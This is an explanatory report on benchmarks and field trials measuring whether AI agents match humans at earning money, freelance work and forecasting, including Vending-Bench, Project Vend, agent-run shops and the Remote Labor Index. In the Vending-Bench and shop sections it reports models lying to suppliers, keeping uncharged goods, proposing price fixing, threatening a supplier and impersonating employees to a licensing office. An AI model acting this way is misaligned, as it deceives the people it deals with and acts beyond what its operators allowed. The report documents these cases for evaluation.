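# How close AI systems are to human level in earning money, producing work and predicting events

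## What "human level" means for money, output and prediction

Researchers have tried for more than seventy years to measure how close machines are to human intelligence, and they still have no agreed way to do it. Exams written for people are poorly suited to the task. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that these exams are meant to distinguish one person from another, so their designers assume that everyone who takes them has the basic features of a human mind. A person who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also read a client's email and notice that the client is angry, but a machine that passes may not be able to. Other tests instead measure how much money a system can earn, the quality and quantity of its output, and how well it predicts events.

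Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of mental work, not only on selected tasks. Definitions differ on what that range includes and which people the system must match. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people define AGI by a list of mental abilities.

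Most of the systems now being tested are language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. A language model that does this well enough can write, answer questions and use tools. An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It takes an action, such as looking something up, running code or paying a bill from a bank account, then uses the result to choose the next one. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and a procedure for the task. Tests of agents always measure the model and scaffold together. A model with a calculator and a place to keep notes may well score higher than the same model without them, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the scaffold.

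### Turing's game and Nilsson's jobs

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. This was the first test by output, because the interrogator sees only the typed answers.

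Turing was more exact than many later writers on human-level AI because he specified the judge, the time and the score. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. The test would be much harder for the same machine if a specialist questioned it for an hour.

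A well-known flaw of Turing's imitation game is that it rewards a machine for copying human weaknesses. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) report the common criticism that this makes the game a test of humanness. They also complain that results depend on who the judges are. One judge mistook a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Researchers have since run versions of the game with language models, but even if a model clearly passed, an employer would learn little about whether to use it for a job.

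In a 2005 paper, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson took his sample of jobs from a list of more than 1,500, according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The sample includes financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree.

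Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. His answer was to ask what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those things. This conflates humans as a group, who do all 1,500 jobs, with individual humans, none of whom does them all. A machine that passed Nilsson's full test would match the whole workforce, which is a far higher bar than matching any one worker.

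His fraction also needs weights, because counting every job title once makes geographers matter as much as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. A good part of the list is also physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that handling objects would remain hard for machines. That left roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

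Suleyman's *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* shifts the test from whether AI can do paid jobs to how much money it makes. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* is closer to Nilsson and argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can hold down a job.

### Prediction as the core of intelligence

The case for measuring prediction comes from theory. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." ("Agent" here means anything that acts, including a person or a dog.) They then turned the sentence into a formula:

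Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low total because it collects a large reward in one fairly complicated environment and next to nothing anywhere else. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments.

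This definition is based on success at goals. It involves prediction because an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to guess which of many explanations is right. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which almost everyone continues with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 next. People prefer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation consistent with the data, and the weights in the formula reward agents, on average, for doing the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their effort conscientious but rejects basing the definition on Occam's razor. That dispute matters little for forecasting tests, which score forecasts against outcomes regardless of the principle used to make them.

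Some theorists put prediction at the centre of intelligence. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, argue that intelligent behaviour in living things is adaptive control that reduces uncertainty when information is limited. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions as ways of measuring people and machines on one scale, and sees much merit in the one based on prediction, mainly because it is fairly easy to check whether a prediction came true.

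Chen recognizes a problem with defining intelligence as prediction alone. If two people predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under this definition. A weather forecasting system would also qualify as intelligent. Chen therefore adds the requirement that the agent must benefit from its predictions. But what counts as a benefit depends on the observer, as Chen concedes. Chen also allows that someone who predicts badly but thinks up many workable courses of action can be highly intelligent, which fits poorly with a definition that requires the benefit to come from the prediction. Still, the two parts of the definition correspond to things people can measure separately, namely the accuracy of a forecast and the money someone makes by acting on it.

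### Four choices behind "human level"

Whether an AI system is above or below human level can depend on which people it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a system translates a ten-page commercial lease from Portuguese into English and makes four errors of meaning. A professional legal translator makes one, while adults picked at random from the English-speaking public, few of whom read Portuguese, make dozens or give up. The system is clearly below human level if the standard is the professional, and far above it if the standard is the general public.

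"Human level" doesn't mean anything definite until the tester names a human comparison group. This is usually the general public, paid professionals or top experts, whose abilities can differ enormously. Legg and Hutter note that even IQ only places a person relative to a larger group. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI running up to "superhuman", but according to Scientific American they gave no way to set the human skill level for the comparison. The phrase is also ambiguous when a system is tested on many tasks. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Artificial intelligence* distinguishes a strong sense, in which the system matches people in every capacity, from a weaker one, in which strengths in some capacities may offset weaknesses in others. It adds that nobody has a clear basis for weighing one capacity against another.

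Anyone who wants to know whether the machine can replace the translator needs to know what it did without human help. If the translator spends twenty minutes correcting the machine's draft, the finished lease may be as good as the translator's own, but it is the work of both. Writing a careful prompt, restarting the system after it gets stuck and picking the best of five drafts also count as help. A client may not care who did what. Davis even argues that whether an AI is at human level may be irrelevant to predicting its usefulness, since a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it.

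Time and cost can also change whether a system counts as human level. The system might do in two minutes, for a few pence, work that takes the translator a day. Letting it make a hundred attempts and having a second program check them may reduce its errors but raise its cost. Theorists disagree on whether time and cost belong in the concept. Legg and Hutter think they don't, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about intelligence but wrong about employment, since employers will not use a machine that does the job at ten times the wage. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Foresight Institute quotes, describes the far more disruptive case in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage.

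Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as success. Nilsson's word "acceptably" leaves that decision to whoever judges the work. A panel of readers might prefer a machine's translation of a lease because it flows better, while a count of errors would favour the professional's. A landlord might ask only whether the lease is acceptable, and one wrong figure in the rent clause would make it unacceptable, however well the other nine pages read.

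### Brier scores and confidence intervals

The usual measure of prediction accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% on every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

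Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. For an event with a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.20. The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecast. It is large for toss-ups and tiny for near-certainties, so a Brier score of 0.10 can be excellent on one set of questions and mediocre on another. Comparisons are fair only when people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, with access to the same news.

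Any score from a limited number of questions or tasks also carries chance error, which researchers usually report as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated this range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. If judges prefer the AI's work in 60 of 100 comparisons, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the AI might be well ahead or barely ahead. With 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to about 57% to 63%.

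At 52 wins in 100, the interval runs from about 42% to 62%. This includes 50%, which would be parity, meaning performance equal to the comparison group's, but it also includes 43%, which would be a clear loss. The result therefore does not establish parity. To do that, a researcher would have to specify beforehand how small a gap counts as no gap, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit within that margin. The interval also does not cover every kind of error. If judges favor long answers, collecting more comparisons will not remove that bias, and a hundred forecasts about a single election carry much less information than a hundred forecasts on unrelated matters.

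### Where each measure can mislead

Income is a useful measure of ability because customers spend their own money and have no marking scheme to game. A business that earns over a long period also has to get many things right, from buying stock to dealing with complaints. But income depends on much besides ability, including starting capital. A 5% return makes $1 million on $20 million, but only $50 on $1,000. Luck can also be mistaken for skill, especially when the winners get most of the attention. If a thousand traders each call ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right.

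In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one to the player each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth round, "yes" is plainly the intelligent answer, but a player who gives it is shot, while a less intelligent player who says no at that point survives. Legal standing is a further complication, because an AI system generally cannot open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name. A person or company has to do it, so a poor result may reflect the paperwork more than the system's ability.

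Experts can inspect output directly, comparing a machine's report with a professional's without knowing which is which and identifying what is wrong with it. The main reason to doubt output as a measure is that a machine can produce large quantities with almost no effort. It can generate ten thousand pages overnight that nobody wants, and people have to read them to find that out. Narrow tests of quality can also mislead. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could earn a respectable IQ score with a bundle of special-purpose programs for shape patterns and number sequences, yet be next to useless at anything else.

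Predictions are scored against what happens, so the score does not depend on a judge's taste. No system can have memorised the answer to a question about next month's inflation figure, because the answer does not exist yet. Forecasts are easy to copy, however. An agent with web access can look up the odds on a betting market, where traders have pooled what they know, and repeat them. It will then score as well as the market without doing any forecasting of its own. To avoid rewarding this, a tester can write new questions for which nobody has published odds, or give every competitor the market's odds and count only the improvement on them.

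## Running a business: Suleyman's million-dollar test, Vending-Bench and Anthropic's shop

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed the best-known test of whether an AI system can make money. In a 2023 essay, he asked whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and he called this the Modern Turing Test. He repeated the question in January 2026. Agarwal reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026) that the next milestone Suleyman is watching for on the way to AGI is "artificial capable intelligence", which means a system that can complete a complicated practical job, whether or not it matches people at everything else.

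The test requires finding a product that people want, getting a manufacturer to make it at a good price, writing the listing, advertising, answering customers, handling returns and reordering before stock runs out. An AI system could do nearly all of this with email and a web browser. It would still need a person to open the bank account and sign the contracts. The tester has to decide how much that person may influence business decisions, because someone who refuses to sign for the AI's worst product ideas is responsible for part of the profit.

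Suleyman's January wording, as Agarwal quotes it, adds that the agent must make the money legally, but it leaves out the web platform and the deadline. Without a deadline the test is trivial, because an index fund that returns 7% a year turns $100,000 into $1 million in 34 years.

The deadline makes the test extremely hard. Nobody seems to have counted how many human entrepreneurs would pass, but the share must be tiny. A seller who earns 20% on each batch of stock and reinvests everything needs thirteen good batches in a row to multiply the money by ten. Doing that in six months leaves two weeks for each batch, including manufacture and shipping. One failure by an AI would prove very little, since almost everyone who runs a decent shop would fail too.

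A single success would not prove that an agent has business skill, because it could be luck. In a fair gamble, where players neither gain nor lose on average, a player has a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. If a hundred agents with no business skill each took that gamble, about ten would end up with $1 million. To tell luck from skill, a tester would have to announce every attempt in advance and give some human sellers the same money and deadline. Twenty attempts would require $2 million in starting money, which is probably why researchers started with a vending machine.

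### A vending machine made of software

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Their first benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), puts a language model agent in charge of a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up products with a search engine and emails wholesalers, whose replies are written by another language model using facts about real companies. Goods reach the agent's storeroom a few days after it orders them. The agent then instructs a sub-agent, a program that stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

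The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. Each product has a usual price, a usual number of daily sales and an elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price goes up by 1%. Suppose a can of cola costs the agent $1, usually sells for $2 and sells ten times a day, with an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent raises the price by 10% to $2.20, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 cans a day, and daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather, raises them when the selection is varied, and adds random noise.

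Each of these jobs is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them for months without losing track. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens (pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word). The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens and had to keep notes on anything older. If it failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row, the run ended early. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

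For a human comparison, Backlund and Petersson had one person with no prior knowledge of the task play for five hours. That person finished with $844.05. Over five runs each, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, while the other seven models averaged less than the human. The human only reached day 67, while the longest model run reached day 222. Despite its high average, Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. The human player thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they played, which is plausible but untested.

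Most of the bad runs began when the agent read a delivery date in a wholesaler's email and sent its sub-agent to restock that morning. The goods only arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have tried again in the afternoon, but in one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving the account and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a supplier one second to pay it $30,926.50 over goods that the supplier had in fact delivered. In another run, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them were carried out.

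A full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns very well. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and across the nine models the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine models are too few for that correlation to be conclusive, but one model also did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

### Version 2 and its leaderboard

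Andon Labs has since released a harsher version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Every run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is the final bank balance.

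These were the highest average balances on 24 September 2026, when Andon Labs added three new models:

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

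Each average comes from only five or six runs, so small differences are not meaningful. Andon Labs gives Opus 5 a margin of plus or minus $2,094, which is many times larger than its lead over Opus 4.7.

All of these scores are far below what a good player could earn. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that. No person has shown that they can earn $63,000 by playing, so the estimate doesn't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would do. Neither does the $844 from version 1, because the rules and the length of the run have changed. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate the models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. That projection is unreliable, though, because GPT-6 Astra alone raised the best score by more than five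 months' worth of gains.

The balances exclude the cost of running the AI. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Subtracting these costs shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,100 to less than $400.

Some of the models also lied to get better prices. Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Astra reached the top without lying by this standard.

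In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. A real shopkeeper who fixed prices like this could face prosecution, and the profits would not count in Suleyman's test, which requires the money to be made "legally".

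In the newest result, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported on 15 November 2026 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It ranked this low even though it recognised the benchmark and recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier closed down or a customer complained, the model suspected a trick. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. It is unclear whether its suspicion led to the small orders.

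Other researchers have simulated a supermarket and a group of online stores that share a warehouse, according to *AutoVend* (2026). Andon Labs went on to test AI in a real business.

### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

Project Vend began in 2025 as a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge and nicknamed it Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

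The shop lost money because Claudius made poor business decisions. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When tungsten cubes became popular in the office, Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

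Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes many changes made at once for the second phase. Claudius ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and got customer-tracking software, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a proper web browser. It also got an AI boss called Seymour Cash and an AI colleague that designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business opened machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

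The model, instructions and tools all changed at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a more capable model. The customers' behaviour changed too, as Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic judged that one of the most helpful changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This made prices higher and waits longer, but kept both realistic.

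The AI boss helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and was lenient in the same ways. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

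People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and they approved each purchase because Claudius had no means of paying. They also helped it avoid legal trouble. Claudius and its boss were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also once offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

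Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try out an AI-run kiosk in their newsroom, and these less friendly customers did more damage. Futurism recounts that the agent began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs put machines in the offices of other AI companies, seven in all according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents running them could pay Andon Labs' staff to help with orders and restocking. This is a sensible rule for any test of earnings, because it counts human help as an expense.

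### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the goods and set the prices, interviewed applicants by phone, hired two employees and found painters for the store. Fortune (2026) explains that a lead agent in businesses like this one acts as chief executive and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to sub-agents.

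People did the tasks that required a physical body or a legal identity. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, and its human team handles personnel matters such as pay when Luna cancels a shift.

NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and that the shop stayed shut for three days because Luna had not scheduled any staff. The shop lost $13,000 before the end of its first month. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even. It predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders correctly thought this unlikely. By mid-September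 the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGATE reporter whom Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes. The reporter found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

It is hard to judge how much of this is Luna's fault. Five months' rent at that address comes to $37,500, and no human manager has tried to run the same shop with the same budget. It is also unclear how much managing Luna does. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it forgot the lateness policy it had written. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First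 Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs, while the founders say they want to find out what agents can't yet do. Both could be true, and neither purpose requires the shop to make a profit.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. When a reporter visited in June, a screen on the wall showed that Mona's balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 in under three months, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the money presumably went on equipment that the café still owns, so the trading loss may be smaller than that 94% drop. But Mona also wasted money on 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Put in Charge of Stockholm Café Struggles*, a digest of other outlets' reports.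 Mona also missed the bakery's order deadlines, so on some days the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Other mistakes could have had more serious consequences than lost stock. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials answer people faster, and after a warning did it again under another employee's name. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist in Stockholm, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

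### Simulated profits and real losses

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its $500 by 31 in a simulated year, three times the multiple Suleyman asks for, while the real shops mostly lost money. Part of the reason is that the simulated business is cheap to run. The vending machine costs $2 a day and needs no paid staff, while the rent on Andon Market alone is about $250 a day. The simulated customers also turn up every day and buy according to a formula, whereas Luna has to attract people to the shop. Vending-Bench also doesn't simulate customers like the engineers at Anthropic's shop, who enjoyed persuading the AI shopkeeper to give up its tungsten.

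The models differ too. Luna and Mona run on Claude and Google's Gemini, while the two best simulated scores belong to OpenAI.

The simulation gives clearer evidence about newer models than the real shops do, because every model faces the same task with the same tools. Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. But newer models do not always earn more, as Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. In the real shops, the clearest gains came from better information, stricter procedures and people who stepped in at the right moment. An employer could buy all of these today, but the agent would then not be earning the profit on its own.

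Nobody appears to have run Suleyman's test as written. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is close in spirit, since AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Its published standings show fifteen businesses, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. Together they had made twelve sales, and each business had lost between $18 and $503. Andon Market is closer in scale, because Luna started with $100,000, as Suleyman's test requires, though it ran a physical shop instead of a web platform. After five months, it was still $940,000 short of passing.

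## Completing freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

An AI agent's performance is easier to judge on freelance projects than in running a shop, which can fail because of its rent or location. In a freelance project, a client describes the work, a professional does it, and the client pays an agreed price. A tester can give the same description to an AI agent, check whether the result is as good as the professional's, and use the agreed price to see what the agent would have earned.

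In *SWE-Lancer* (2025), Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first tried this with software. They collected more than 1,400 jobs, which had paid $1 million in total, from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. A model earned the price of a coding job if its code passed a set of tests, and the price of a management job if it picked the same proposal as the original manager. The models of early 2025 failed most of the jobs. OpenAI was still publishing scores on the coding jobs in early 2026, but as a percentage solved instead of a dollar total.

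In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which extended the idea well beyond software.

### How the index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 a project. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few dozen projects from other places, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. One project is to make five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another is to build a browser game in which falling objects merge.

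The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, and the most expensive cost $22,500. The 240 projects total more than 6,000 hours of work and $143,991. The freelancers reported the hours and prices themselves, sometimes by estimating a fair price, and 5% of the projects have no price.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority verdict stands. They can decide that the AI's work is worse and that a reasonable client would reject it, that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, or that it does so and is also of higher quality. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get either of the last two verdicts. Evaluators are supposed to forgive a small flaw in the AI's work if the professional's has the same flaw.

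Evaluators know which version is the professional's, and their training covers typical AI mistakes, such as nonsense text in images. This could make them harsher on the AI, but it also helps them find real faults in the 11 minutes they spend on each project on average.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined all the AI work that evaluators had accepted, and judged 50 randomly chosen projects themselves, finding none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But with only 50 projects, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as 5.8%, more than double the best score at the time.

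### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The highest score at release was 2.5%, by an agent called Manus. The next results in the table come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November results come from a ranking dated 10 November 2026 in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

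| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini Argon | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
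| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Many reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first published. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so that score represents about 35 completed projects. The Center has since changed the score to 15.8%, presumably after testing the rest.

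Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these scores. For 99 successes in 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 35% to 48%, so Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra by only one project, which could easily be due to chance.

The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. This fits the past year well, as the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings. But it can double only once more, to about 83%, before reaching the 100% limit. The last projects may also be the hardest, in which case the rise will slow well before 100%.

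### What 38 projects are worth

Because project prices vary widely, the share of projects an agent completes can differ from the share of the total value it completes. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects each, worth $858 and $1,280 respectively. The most expensive project accounts for almost 16% of the total value, as much as 112 projects at the median price.

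*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July announcement, gives automation rates but no dollar totals. If the 38 projects Fable 5 completed were of average value, they were worth about $24,000. If they averaged $287, like the ones Manus completed, they were worth about $10,900, which is under 8% of the total value of the index's projects and half of what the automation rate would suggest.

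Mazeika and colleagues also measure the percentage a client could save by using AI, which they call autoflation. For each project, they take the cheaper of the professional's price and the cost of an AI version that evaluators accepted. They then compare the total with the cost of hiring professionals for everything. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes the $200 one for $5. The total falls from $1,000 to $805, so autoflation is 19.5%. The measure described on the leaderboard instead averages the percentage saved on each project. This gives 32.5% in the example, because all three projects count equally.

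Neither measure counts the money spent on failed attempts. This hardly mattered in 2025, when the average attempt cost $2.34, but the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each accepted project would have cost $947, well above the average professional price of $633. The real cost was lower, since the Center set the limit high enough for most attempts to finish before reaching it. Even so, a client who tries the AI first has to pay for its failed attempts and for someone to identify them.

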